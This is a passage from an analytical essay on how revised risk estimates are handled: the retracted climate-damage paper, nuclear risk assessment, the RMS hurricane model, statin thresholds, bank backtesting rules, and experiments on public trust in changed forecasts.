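| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual loss, in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Annual loss compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

*Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). A correction would have been enough if only the median had mattered. The authors plan to submit a new version for peer review.

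Retraction was justified because the published data and method no longer supported the published result. PIK's revised 17.4% combines the effects of corrected data and new controls, so readers also need to know what the original method gives on the corrected data. Hsiang accused the team of changing the setup to get the answer they wanted, and PIK replied that every change responded to an issue the critics had raised. Hsiang's 6% isn't a corrected estimate, because it leaves out a country whose corrected data are valid evidence. But the dispute shows that the estimated loss depended on modelling choices that no peer reviewer had yet examined.

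The wider range also matters more than the lower median. "Likely" in climate science usually means about two chances in three. If the errors are roughly normal, the original median was about 2.3 standard deviations above zero loss, and the revised one is about 1.5. A 95% range would have excluded zero before the revision and would include it now. Schötz had argued that the results were statistically insignificant once properly corrected. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his points and still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. If he is right, even the new range is too narrow, but the authors answered that correlations decayed with distance.

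PIK also reports that removing Uzbekistan now leaves the estimate within the main range. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the revised range starts at 6%, the same figure Hsiang's team got by removing Uzbekistan from the original analysis.

The authors maintain that their qualitative conclusions agree with the wider literature. According to PIK (2025), these include that climate change does substantial economic damage and that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious action to limit it. These conclusions may well be right, but support for them now has to come from other studies. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the dispute does not discredit the field. The critics' own result supports this, since the estimate without Uzbekistan agrees closely with earlier work. The retraction therefore counts much more against one unusually high estimate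 than against the practice of estimating climate damage from past weather and growth.

One prominent user was the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios. In November 2024 it adopted the paper's damage function, a formula that converts changes in climate into lost output, and its projected losses rose significantly (NGFS 2024). Hopper, a critic, questioned why the NGFS would rely on a single paper when researchers had reached no consensus. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke quotes him as saying he also alerted the lead author and *Nature*'s editors to problems with the paper and got no reply.

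After the critiques appeared in August 2025, NGFS posted a notice that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results", though nobody had yet peer-reviewed the revision. After the retraction, NGFS narrowed the use of the old figures while it prepared new ones. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account, listed the outputs that did not depend on the paper, and promised an updated method by the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee. Roger Pielke (2025) argued in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that NGFS should have replaced the damage function at once. On 23 October 2026, the latest entries in NGFS's publications list, going back to April, included no replacement scenarios, but the deadline had not yet passed.

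### Can institutions explain away any failure?

The sociologist John Downer has a less flattering explanation of why nuclear risk assessment keeps its credibility. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), he argues that public accounts of the 2011 disaster in Japan allowed experts to disown it, and that the same had happened after earlier accidents. He describes four defences. Experts can deny that the assessment failed, for example because the tsunami was larger than any the designers had claimed the plant could withstand. They can accept that it failed but deny that this matters for plants with other designs and regulators. They can blame people who broke the rules the assessment relied on. Or they can admit a flaw and say they have fixed it.

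Any of these defences may be true of a particular accident. Downer's worry is that, between them, they can excuse every accident, so that no failure ever counts against the method. The core-melt record shows how much excuses can matter. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate, the world should have had 0.75 core-melt accidents by the end of 2012 instead of three:

| Accidents counted | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
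|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4% |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 17% |
| Fukushima only | 53% |
| None | 100% |

A conventional 5% test rejects the study's figure if all three accidents are counted, but not if one is excluded. With two excluded, the accident record is unsurprising given that figure.

Anyone who leaves out Chernobyl because the study covered only American plants must also leave out the Soviet reactors' years of safe operation. If those made up, say, a fifth of all reactor-years, the 17% would fall to 12%. Applied strictly, the same limit would exclude Fukushima and leave only American experience. Operators' mistakes partly caused the accident at Three Mile Island, but that is not a comparable reason to leave it out. Rasmussen's team had included human error in the model, so the accident was a fair test of it.

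Defenders of PRA can answer Downer that analysts rebuilt their models and made new claims that others could check. This is a good answer for claims about which hazards matter. The finding about small leaks and human error was on record before Three Mile Island. The Lewis review's doubts about fires and earthquakes led to a specific question, and NUREG-1150's answer contradicted the original study. Rasmussen also gave his sponsors a core-melt risk about fifty times the one-in-a-million figure they expected, which suggests the method can do more than reassure.

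The answer is much weaker for the total. Suppose a rebuilt model estimates the rate of core damage at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A fleet of 400 reactors would have to run for about 750 years without an accident before we could conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher. Analysts who announce that they have repaired the total therefore run almost no risk of being proved wrong in their lifetimes. Downer is right about this, and von Hippel raised much the same doubt in his 1978 footnote.

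### Telling repair from excuse

A repair stays within limits that the analysts stated before the failure. If they said that their model covered only American plants, a foreign accident may fall outside it. If they discover that limit only after the accident, they are redefining what the model covers to protect the estimate. Space shuttle managers did something similar when they came to accept eroded seals.

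The analysts should also publish each change separately, including the ones that hurt their conclusion. Correcting the data and changing the method in one step may be honest, but readers then cannot tell whether the conclusion held only because the method changed. The result is even more convincing if critics agree on the new method before anyone runs it.

Another sign of how seriously an institution takes a faulty estimate is whether it changes how it uses that estimate. The NRC restricted how its staff could use the Reactor Safety Study and checked where they had already relied on it. An institution that admits serious faults but keeps using the estimate exactly as before is treating the admission as a formality. The opposite mistake is to discard a useful ranking of hazards because the estimate of total risk proved unreliable. NRC staff could have lost the study's warning about small leaks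 that way.

The most telling evidence for this decision comes from new predictions that could soon prove wrong. A reactor model can predict how often pumps fail or small leaks occur, even if its core-melt estimate will remain untested for centuries. If the same kind of fault recurs in successive versions, such as a range that is always too narrow, the repairs are not fixing the cause, and the case for dropping the method grows stronger.

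Kotz and his colleagues can meet these standards in their resubmission by reporting what the original method gives on the corrected data, repeating the test of removing one country at a time, and stating in advance what their model implies for regional growth in years whose data it has not yet used. If removing one small country still cuts the estimate by two-thirds, they will not have repaired the method.

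## What professional users do when a model is revised

Professional users often have to act before experts agree on a model's revision. An insurer may have policies to renew in June, a doctor may have a patient in the room, and a bank may have to report its capital at the end of the quarter. These users rarely built the model, so they can't repair or withdraw it. They have to decide how much of the revision to accept and whether limits they set with the old figures still make sense.

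### The 2011 hurricane model

Insurers use catastrophe models to price hurricane cover. The software simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the damage each would do to the insured buildings, and adds up the claims. One important output is the 100-year loss, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in any year.

In February 2011 the Californian firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The broker Guy Carpenter's market report, *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), called it the largest version change in the firm's history. Insurers' modelled losses typically rose by 20% to 100%, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011), by Nakada, then a managing director at RMS, put the rise in the 100-year loss for the whole industry at about 50%.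 The broker Marsh thought individual results could range from a fall of 50% to a rise of 300% (Leader's Edge's *A Mighty Wind* (2011)). When Florida approved the model, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the state's expected losses rose by only 6.5% and that wind risk fell in some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade.

RMS had new data and had changed its assumptions. Hurricane Ike came ashore in Texas in 2008 and did damage as far as the Great Lakes, and modelled losses were well below actual losses, according to Liberty Mutual Reinsurance (2012). In the old model, winds weakened too quickly over land. RMS raised inland wind speeds, reassessed how easily buildings and roofs fail, and increased the losses from storm surge. One broker said that the revision "makes Ohio a coastal state", in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). Ike was good evidence that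 the old inland losses were too low, though a single storm couldn't show by how much. Banham, in *Model Mayhem*, reports that Hurricane Irene then persuaded some reluctant insurers in August 2011. Irene was weak evidence for the revision, because it did more damage by flooding than by wind.

Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich complained that he had essentially the same portfolio as the day before: "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." The hazard was indeed the same, but an insurer holds capital against what it knows about the hazard, and that had changed. He had better reason to worry about the rating agencies, which judge whether insurers hold enough capital. Standard & Poor's had put 17 catastrophe bonds on watch for a possible downgrade because of version 11. Investors in these bonds lose money if a specified disaster happens. Nakada reports that the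 agencies eventually downgraded 12 bonds and asked for new estimates only where RMS had done the original modelling. Two identical bonds could therefore have different ratings.

Banham gives an example of how a revised model can push an insurer over a fixed limit. Insurers generally avoid exposing more than 20% of their capital to one catastrophe. A company with $500 million in capital and a modelled loss of $100 million is exactly at the limit. If the new version of the model puts the loss at $150 million, the company risks a downgrade unless it raises its capital to $750 million or cuts its exposure by a third.

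### Prices that stayed put

Bond investors found another way to absorb the change. They had usually priced catastrophe bonds with a rule of thumb, in which the spread is the interest paid above a safe rate:

spread = 2 × expected annual loss + 5%.

A bond with an expected loss of 1% a year paid 7%. Version 11 roughly doubled expected losses, so the rule would have required 9%. Nakada found that bonds kept trading at about their old prices, so buyers had in effect halved the multiplier to 1.

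He concluded that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk but used something else to set the overall price. US nuclear regulators drew the same distinction between comparisons and totals after the Lewis review. Investors may also simply have doubted version 11, since bonds modelled by other firms were selling well at the old multiples.

Nakada found the unchanged prices reassuring. By his calculation, a diversified investor needs a spread of 3.5% on a bond with a 1% expected loss and 6% on one with a 2% expected loss, so a 7% spread was still enough. But if version 11 was right, investors who thought they had a margin of 3.5 percentage points for model error had only 1 point, and another revision of that size would have left them underpaid.

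Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, raised prices. An executive at Munich Reinsurance America told PropertyCasualty360 that rates for large US property renewals rose by more than 10% in June and July, largely because of version 11. Heavy catastrophe losses elsewhere also pushed prices up, so nobody can isolate the model's share. By October, RMS claimed that 90% of its clients had adopted the new wind and surge models. A month later, Nakada wrote that insurers had yet to use them fully in pricing and in deciding how much cover to buy.

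RMS was right to refuse to soften the results for clients who found them hard to deal with. Spreading a justified 50% rise over five annual releases would have made the revisions predictable, a sign of an inefficient forecast, and insurers would have sold underpriced cover in the meantime.

### What blending cures

Many insurers decided that they shouldn't depend on one supplier. They could license models from RMS and rivals such as AIR and EQECAT, then average the results. Analysts with access to the simulated storms could also pool two sets of them and reweight the storms so that the total number per year stayed the same, a method that Guy Carpenter (2011) describes.

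Blending models makes revisions smaller. Suppose one model gives a loss of $100 million and another gives $110 million, for an average of $105 million. If the first rises to $150 million, the average rises to $130 million, an increase of 24% instead of 50%. The smaller increase is an improvement if the revision went too far, but if $150 million is correct, the blended figure is 13% too low.

The better argument for blending models is that they make different mistakes, which partly cancel. RMS's *A Weight on Your Mind* (2013) makes this argument and cites Alan Calder, Andrew Couper and Joseph Lo of the reinsurer Aspen Re, who thought blending was most valid where experts have wide and legitimate disagreements. RMS also advises users to validate each model before blending, because including a bad model can make the result worse.

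How much cancels depends on how far the errors are shared. If each of n models has an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

Averaging four models halves the uncertainty if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 8% of the uncertainty, and adding more models can't raise that above 11%. Shared errors largely cancel when engineers compare two similar reactor designs, but averaging models doesn't reduce them.

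Estimates for Florida suggest that hurricane models do share errors. Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2013) compares four firms' figures for the 100-year loss on the same set of insured homes, from before version 11:

| Firm | 100-year loss, $ billion | 95% range, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | 50.6 | 48.4–52.7 |
| RMS | 47.5 | 25.8–74.5 |
| EQECAT | 56.3 | 17.9–103.2 |
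| ARA | 62.1 | 43.0–145.7 |

The highest estimate is only 31% above the lowest, while in three of the ranges the top is between about three and nearly six times the bottom. Independent errors that large would usually scatter the estimates more widely. All four firms learn from the same short record of hurricanes, which probably explains some of the agreement. AIR's range excludes all three of its rivals' estimates, so either it is much too narrow or it covers only part of the uncertainty.

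An error that every model shares can be very large. Before the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, scientists generally agreed that an earthquake of that size could not happen on the Japan Trench. PropertyCasualty360's *Mapping the Landscape* (2012) points out that no blend of models would have included it. It also cites a warning from the Association of British Insurers that a simple blend can increase uncertainty and give "a false sense of security".

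### Forming an in-house view

The British association's guide encouraged insurers to take responsibility for their own estimate of risk. According to *An Approach to Own Your Own View of Risk* (Waller, 2013), this involves understanding the models, justifying decisions about them, and documenting the assumptions. The insurance market Lloyd's used version 11 as the worked example in *Validation of External Cat Models*, its guidance on checking a supplier's model.

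An in-house view often takes the form of a loading, an amount added for risks the insurer thinks the model misses. Nakada says users commonly added loadings to version 10 and could reduce them under version 11. Suppose an insurer had added 30% to a modelled loss of $100 million because the inland winds in version 10 looked too weak. Version 11 corrects the winds and gives $150 million. The insurer should then drop the loading, so its own estimate rises from $130 million to $150 million, or 15%. If it keeps the loading, its estimate becomes $195 million because the correction for inland winds is counted twice.

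Guy Carpenter (2018) says that insurers with a customised view are generally less affected by model changes. They may have already spotted the fault, or they may adjust their loadings until they get the old answer back, and outsiders can't tell which. An insurer can show which it is doing by recording the reason for each loading before the next version arrives, then removing the loading when the new version addresses that reason.

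### Resetting a treatment threshold

Doctors faced a revision in the opposite direction. They often estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. From 2013, American doctors made this estimate with the pooled cohort equations. In 2023, the American Heart Association released replacement equations called PREVENT, which use more recent patient data, drop race as an input and add kidney function. The new estimates are about 40% to 50% lower, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a summary of the current US guideline.

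Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, compared the two sets of equations in a national sample. Healio (2024) reported that if doctors had adopted PREVENT and kept the old thresholds, the number of US adults eligible for preventive statins would have fallen from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how the thresholds were set.

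Suppose a statin prevents a share r of heart attacks and strokes, and a patient considers its costs and side effects as bad as an extra chance h of having one. If p is the patient's risk without the drug, treatment is worthwhile when p × r is greater than h, or

p > h / r.

If r were 25% and h were 0.75%, the threshold would be 3%. The formula doesn't depend on the equations doctors use to estimate p, so a threshold derived from benefits and harms measured in trials should stay the same when a better risk model replaces the old one. If fewer patients then qualify for treatment, the old model was causing overtreatment.

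Many thresholds were instead set based on the old model's estimates. A committee may have chosen 5% because it was content to treat the people whom the old equations put at 5% or more. If every new estimate is 40% lower, the threshold has to fall to 3% to cover the same people. Leaving it at 5% would change the treatment policy without anyone having decided to. The insurers' 20% limit raises the same difficulty. If the old hurricane models understated losses by a third, companies that thought they were risking 20% of their capital were risking 30%, and somebody has to decide which level they meant to accept.

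The 2026 guideline lowered the threshold for considering treatment to 3%. Guideline Central gives two reasons. A 3% threshold under PREVENT selects about as many adults as 5% did under the old equations, and trials found that benefits exceeded harms in people with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. The trial evidence is the better reason, because matching the old total would preserve any overtreatment that the old equations caused. Matching the total also doesn't select the same people. For example, the new equations include kidney function, so patients with poor kidney function can move up the risk ranking while others move down.

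PREVENT may also understate the risk patients face without treatment. Some of the people whose records went into the equations were taking statins, which lowered their rate of heart attacks, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025), a study led by Ming-Sum Lee of Kaiser Permanente, tested both sets of equations with patients grouped by statin use. PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who did not receive statins, and the older equations came closer, according to Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT*. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore reflect a change of definition, from risk without treatment to risk under present-day care. This supports the lower threshold, since an untreated patient with a PREVENT estimate of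 3% may be at greater risk than that.

Nearly 25 million more US adults are eligible for statins under the new guideline than under the previous one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk, which the guideline now also considers. The total includes people covered only by the guideline's weaker recommendations, and a count based on the strongest ones alone would be very different. Eligibility rose even though the new model nearly halved the risk estimates, so anyone who inferred the change in risk from the number of prescriptions would get its direction wrong.

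### A response fixed in advance

Bank regulators, unlike insurers and doctors, decided how they would respond before seeing the new figures. Their value-at-risk test, which triggered JPMorgan's extra charge, covers the past 250 trading days and counts each day with a loss above the model's estimate as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions. If there are five or more, regulators use a set table to raise the multiplier that converts the model's output into required capital.

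The table below combines the current international standard, from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, with the US rule still in force, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations). The last column comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Basel multiplier | US multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model is accurate |
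|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | 1.70 | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The Basel multipliers are lower because they apply to a different measure of loss. Countries are adopting them at different speeds. EU banks stay on older rules until 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. The UK plans to apply the new rules for internal models from 2028, and the US reopened consultation on its version in March 2026, as the European Commission notes.

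For example, a US bank's value at risk might have averaged $100 million over the past 60 days. US rules also require a stressed version, calculated with data from a financial crisis, which might have averaged $200 million. With four exceptions, the bank needs 3 × ($100 million + $200 million), or $900 million, for these two parts of its capital requirement. With six, the multiplier is 3.5 and the bank needs $1,050 million. The extra $150 million applies until the next quarterly count.

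The size of the increase has a statistical basis. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's limit covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% limit is about 1.13 times the 98% limit, and 1.5 × 1.13 is 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 2.0. The table therefore raises the bank's figure by about as much as it appears to fall short. The Basel Committee writes that concern about more frequent extreme losses also influenced the increments, but the normal calculation reproduces nearly all of them with no allowance for such losses. If daily results followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the multiplier for five exceptions would be about 1.96.

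Fixing the response beforehand protects against panic, because one terrible day counts as only one exception and four exceptions carry no penalty. It also leaves less room for excuses, because the bank has to explain every exception in writing, but the explanation doesn't normally remove it from the count. Even after a bank repairs its model, the old exceptions count until they are more than 250 days old. If the bank can't calculate its loss or its limit on some day, Basel's rules count that day as an exception too.

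Supervisors can still let a bank disregard an exception if it came from a risk for which the bank already holds enough separate capital, and the US regulator can order a different adjustment. Governments can also change the rules. In 2026 the European Commission temporarily relaxed parts of the new requirements for internal models, including a test of whether a model's daily profits and losses match the bank's own. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), its reason was competition with banks in countries that were delaying the rules, not how well the models worked.

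### Bad luck and gaming

Of twenty banks with perfectly accurate models, about two will have five or more exceptions in a given year and be penalised. A model whose limit covers 98% of days instead of 99% produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer. The Basel Committee concluded that no single cut-off could make it rare both to penalise accurate models and to pass faulty ones. It therefore treats five to nine exceptions as a warning and ten or more as near-certain evidence of a fault. Six exceptions are about 5.5 times as likely at 98% coverage as at 99%. Because bad days cluster, accurate models fail the test more often than the table implies, and many can fail at once in a crisis.

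Banks can also make a poor model look better by including fees in the results they compare with its loss limit. If a trading desk loses $102 million and earns $5 million in fees on the same day, its net loss of $97 million is within a limit of $100 million. US rules exclude fees from the comparison for this reason. Basel's rules require banks to count the days when losses exceed the limit twice, once using actual results and once holding the previous day's positions fixed, and use the higher count.

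Backtests count exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's limit, but ignore the size of those losses. Suppose a position earns a little on 299 days out of 300 and loses $200 million on the remaining day. A 99% limit doesn't reflect a loss that rare, and the position would cause five exceptions in fewer than 1 year in 500. Basel's newer capital measure, expected shortfall, averages the worst losses and would include this one, but the backtest still only counts exceptions.

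The multiplier also stops rising at ten exceptions, which gives a bank a reason to cheat on a large scale. If the US bank's true value at risk is $100 million, an honest report leads to a requirement of $300 million for that part of its capital. If the bank reports $50 million, it will have far more than ten exceptions, but even at the maximum multiplier of 4 it needs only $200 million. By the table alone, understating the risk by more than a quarter lowers the requirement. The deterrent is the supervisor's power to forbid the model altogether, and the table leaves that decision to the supervisor's judgement.

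## How the public reads a revised estimate

Insurers, doctors and banks can usually find out why a model changed, but most members of the public see only an old figure and a new one, often in a news report, and must interpret the difference themselves. Psychologists study how people do this by showing volunteers pairs of estimates and measuring how large the risk seems to them, how much they trust the source, and what they are willing to do. A revision can change one of these reactions without changing the others.

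### Expecting the next revision

In February 2015 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society put the chance of an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, at 48%, down from 63% a month earlier. The best guess at the March figure was 48%, because a sound forecast already includes any change the forecaster expects. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, open with this case and go on to five experiments in which most people reasoned differently. They expected a figure that had fallen to fall again, and one that had risen to rise again. (In March the institute announced that El Niño had arrived.)

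In the first experiment, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist. In 2013 she gave a 70% chance that the world would be about 3°C warmer by 2100. Half the students learned that her figure in 2000 had been 60%, and the other half that it had been 80%. They then guessed what she would say in ten years, and answered a similar question about sea level. In the second experiment, 243 Americans answered the temperature question online, and half of them were told that the forecasts came from a computer model. In the third, 101 Norwegian students guessed an expert's next forecast of the grain harvest.

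Both groups in each row of the table saw the same latest forecast:

| Forecast | Latest figure | Average guess after a rise | Average guess after a fall | Effect size (d) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, students | 70% | 75.4% | 62.2% | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Sea level, students | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 36.9 cm | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Temperature, from a scientist | 70% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Temperature, from a computer | 70% | 69.2% | 59.5% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
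| Chance of a good harvest | 60% | 65.3% | 48.3% | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Harvest per 1,000 m² | 500 kg | 512 kg | 426 kg | 1.0 | 0.43 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the guesses within each group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column converts the same gap to λ from Nordhaus's test, which is the share of one revision that people expect the next one to repeat. Both columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Comparing the groups cancels out anything that affected both, such as some people's very low guesses for the computer.

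Hohle and Teigen consider the latest forecast the most rational guess, but only 10% to 16% of people in each experiment gave it. Nordhaus found that real forecasters tend to revise too slowly, so people who know this have a reason to expect another revision in the same direction. The computer condition tested this explanation, since pride and habit wouldn't slow a computer's revisions. About as many people followed the trend for the computer (68%) as for the scientist (73%), so expecting experts to be stubborn can't be the whole explanation.

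People also extrapolated further than real forecasts would justify. For probabilities, their λ ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, compared with about 0.4 for average forecasts of economic growth. The comparison is rough because growth and climate are different subjects.

Hohle and Teigen suggest that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. If the sea itself had risen from 20 to 40 cm, it would make sense to expect a further rise. They also concede that the questionnaire may have encouraged the effect, because people assume that a researcher who mentions an old figure wants them to use it. News reports also mention old figures, so this objection is weaker than it would be for a purely artificial task.

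### Whether the risk feels larger

The evidence that a raised estimate makes people more afraid is weaker than the evidence that it makes them expect a further rise. In Hohle and Teigen's fourth experiment, 78 students considered three mountains, all with a "yellow" (moderate) landslide risk. Two weeks earlier, one had been green, one had been red, and one had already been yellow. 61% of the students thought residents of the mountain that had been green would worry most, and 28% chose the one that had been red. But the students split almost evenly between those two mountains on which landslide would surprise them more.

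The fifth experiment asked 210 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how worried they would be living in a city with a certain earthquake risk. Separate groups read about a rise from 20% to 35%, a steady 40%, and a fall from 60% to 45%. Their average worry was 4.43, 4.25 and 4.35, with no significant differences. Hohle and Teigen took this to mean that the trend had little effect on worry. However, the city with the rising risk also had the lowest current risk, which may have offset the effect of the rise. Another group saw all three cities together and worried least about the one at 35%, even though most expected its risk to keep rising. Comparing places seems to make people pay more attention to the level of a risk.

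Sam Maglio and Evan Polman avoided this problem by giving everyone the same current figure. Collins's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* reports that they told 76 people on a university campus that barn swallows had a 30% chance of extinction by 2050, and that the earlier estimate had been 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The extinction felt 11% closer to people who heard that the estimate had risen than to people who heard that it hadn't changed, and 36% closer than to people who heard that it had fallen. These percentages come from a seven-point scale and can't be compared with the effect sizes above.

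An older experiment that Hohle and Teigen reanalysed had a similar result. Participants read that a criminal profiler had revised a suspect's probability of guilt by 20 percentage points, up or down, to either 40% or 60%. The direction of the revision explained slightly more of the variation in how convinced they were of the suspect's guilt than the final figure did.

Maglio and Polman ran ten studies, but they all appeared in one paper. In her University of Vienna master's thesis, *What are the Odds?*, Vrablicz (2021) noted that nobody had yet replicated the link between revisions and how close an event feels. She tested a related idea, that people think more abstractly about an event after its probability falls, and found no support for it. That result is only weak evidence against Maglio and Polman, because her prediction relied on a more basic link between low probability and abstract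 thinking, which she also failed to reproduce. The trend's effect on what forecasts people expect is therefore well supported within its own set of experiments, while its effect on how dangerous something feels is plausible but less certain.

### Trust after a changed forecast

Weather forecasters sometimes delay a revision because they fear that changing their minds will make people trust them less. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of destructive winds for Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration.

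To compare how much trust people lose when a forecast changes and when it turns out wrong, Burgeno and Joslyn asked students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. In their first experiment, 363 students saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, and then learned how much snow fell. Students lost two points for closing a school and six for leaving it open in six inches of snow or more, and they could exchange their remaining points for cash. The forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday in half of the main trials. It also turned out wrong in half of those trials, always by enough to point to the wrong decision.

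After learning each outcome, the students rated their trust on a six-point scale. Trust averaged 3.21 for consistent forecasts and 3.07 for changed ones, compared with 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. The published effect sizes are 0.24 for inconsistency and 0.79 for inaccuracy. Dividing these differences in average trust by the spread of ratings between people gives about 0.16 and 0.48, so by either measure inaccuracy lowered trust about three times as much as inconsistency did. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the errors were somewhat larger than the changes and made the students lose points.

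Even so, the figures suggest that withholding a justified revision is a poor way to protect trust. The forecaster avoids a loss of 0.14 points but risks one of 0.42, so withholding protects trust only if keeping the outdated forecast raises the chance of being wrong by less than about 33 percentage points. That calculation ignores the harm a wrong forecast does to people who rely on it.

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes a later experiment in which 398 students did the same task with 130 pairs of forecasts from historical records. In contrast to the earlier result, students trusted changed forecasts more than unchanged ones. Inaccuracy still reduced trust, but by less when the forecast included the probability of six inches or more.

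Several differences in design could explain the reversal. In 2020, the forecasts came from four named companies, each of which either always changed its forecast or never did, and a company that changes its forecast every week may look incompetent. In 2023, they came from a single service that sometimes changed its forecast and sometimes didn't. The 2020 experiment also made revised forecasts wrong exactly as often as unrevised ones, so students gained nothing from an update. With real records, updates are generally more accurate than the forecasts they replace. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that changes alerted people to uncertainty and made them more careful. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

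### Trust after changed advice

Changes in health guidance have been more damaging. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, recruited 300 people in Canada and the United States in October 2020 to read four short passages about COVID-19. One group's passages emphasised change, such as officials first advising against masks and then recommending them, while the other group's presented the advice as consistent.

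People who read about changes rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read about consistency, and that of scientists 0.44 points lower. They also rated scientists 0.36 points less trustworthy and the authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, though the difference for the authorities narrowly missed statistical significance. Since nobody read a neutral version, the experiment can't show how much of these gaps came from change lowering the ratings and how much from consistency raising them.

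Gretton and colleagues also describe a study by Rafkin and colleagues (2020) that is closer to the case of a revised estimate. Some participants first read statements in which President Trump played down the virus. All participants then read later statements in which he acknowledged the danger. Those who read both sets of statements found the government less credible and adjusted their own estimates of deaths less when they saw official projections. The cause may have been the inconsistency or a conflict between the early statements and what people already believed about the pandemic.

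Several differences could explain why changed health advice reduced trust more than a changed snow forecast did. A reversal on masks implies that people who obeyed the first instruction did the wrong thing. Snow forecasts change all the time, and the students soon saw which one was right. Burgeno and Joslyn also measured confidence in the quality of a forecast, whereas Gretton and colleagues asked about the people giving the advice. A revised risk estimate for a dam or a reactor resembles the health case in one important way, since the public may wait decades for an outcome that shows whether the new figure was better.

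### When an "unlikely" event happens

People can also lose trust in a forecast that nobody has revised. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people that lava from an erupting volcano might travel 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both expressions, in either order. People rated the volcanologist's expertise and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 km.

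The volcanologist's credibility fell in every group when the event occurred, although an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. It fell most when he had said only "unlikely" and least when he had given only the number. Adding a number after "unlikely" did little to reduce the loss. The researchers' preferred explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it feels like a contradiction when the event happens.

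A second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood or a forest fire, added a range of 10–30%. The range preserved credibility as well as the single number did, and both did better than the word. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no significant differences between a single number, a wide range and a narrower range of 15–25%. These results offer some reassurance to analysts who fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. But 10–30% is narrow compared with the ranges that honest analysis of rare disasters often requires, and readers might react differently to a range that spans a factor of a hundred.

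The advantage of numbers may also be limited to unlikely events. In earlier work by the same team, the format made no difference when an event described as "likely" did not happen.

### What people do about it

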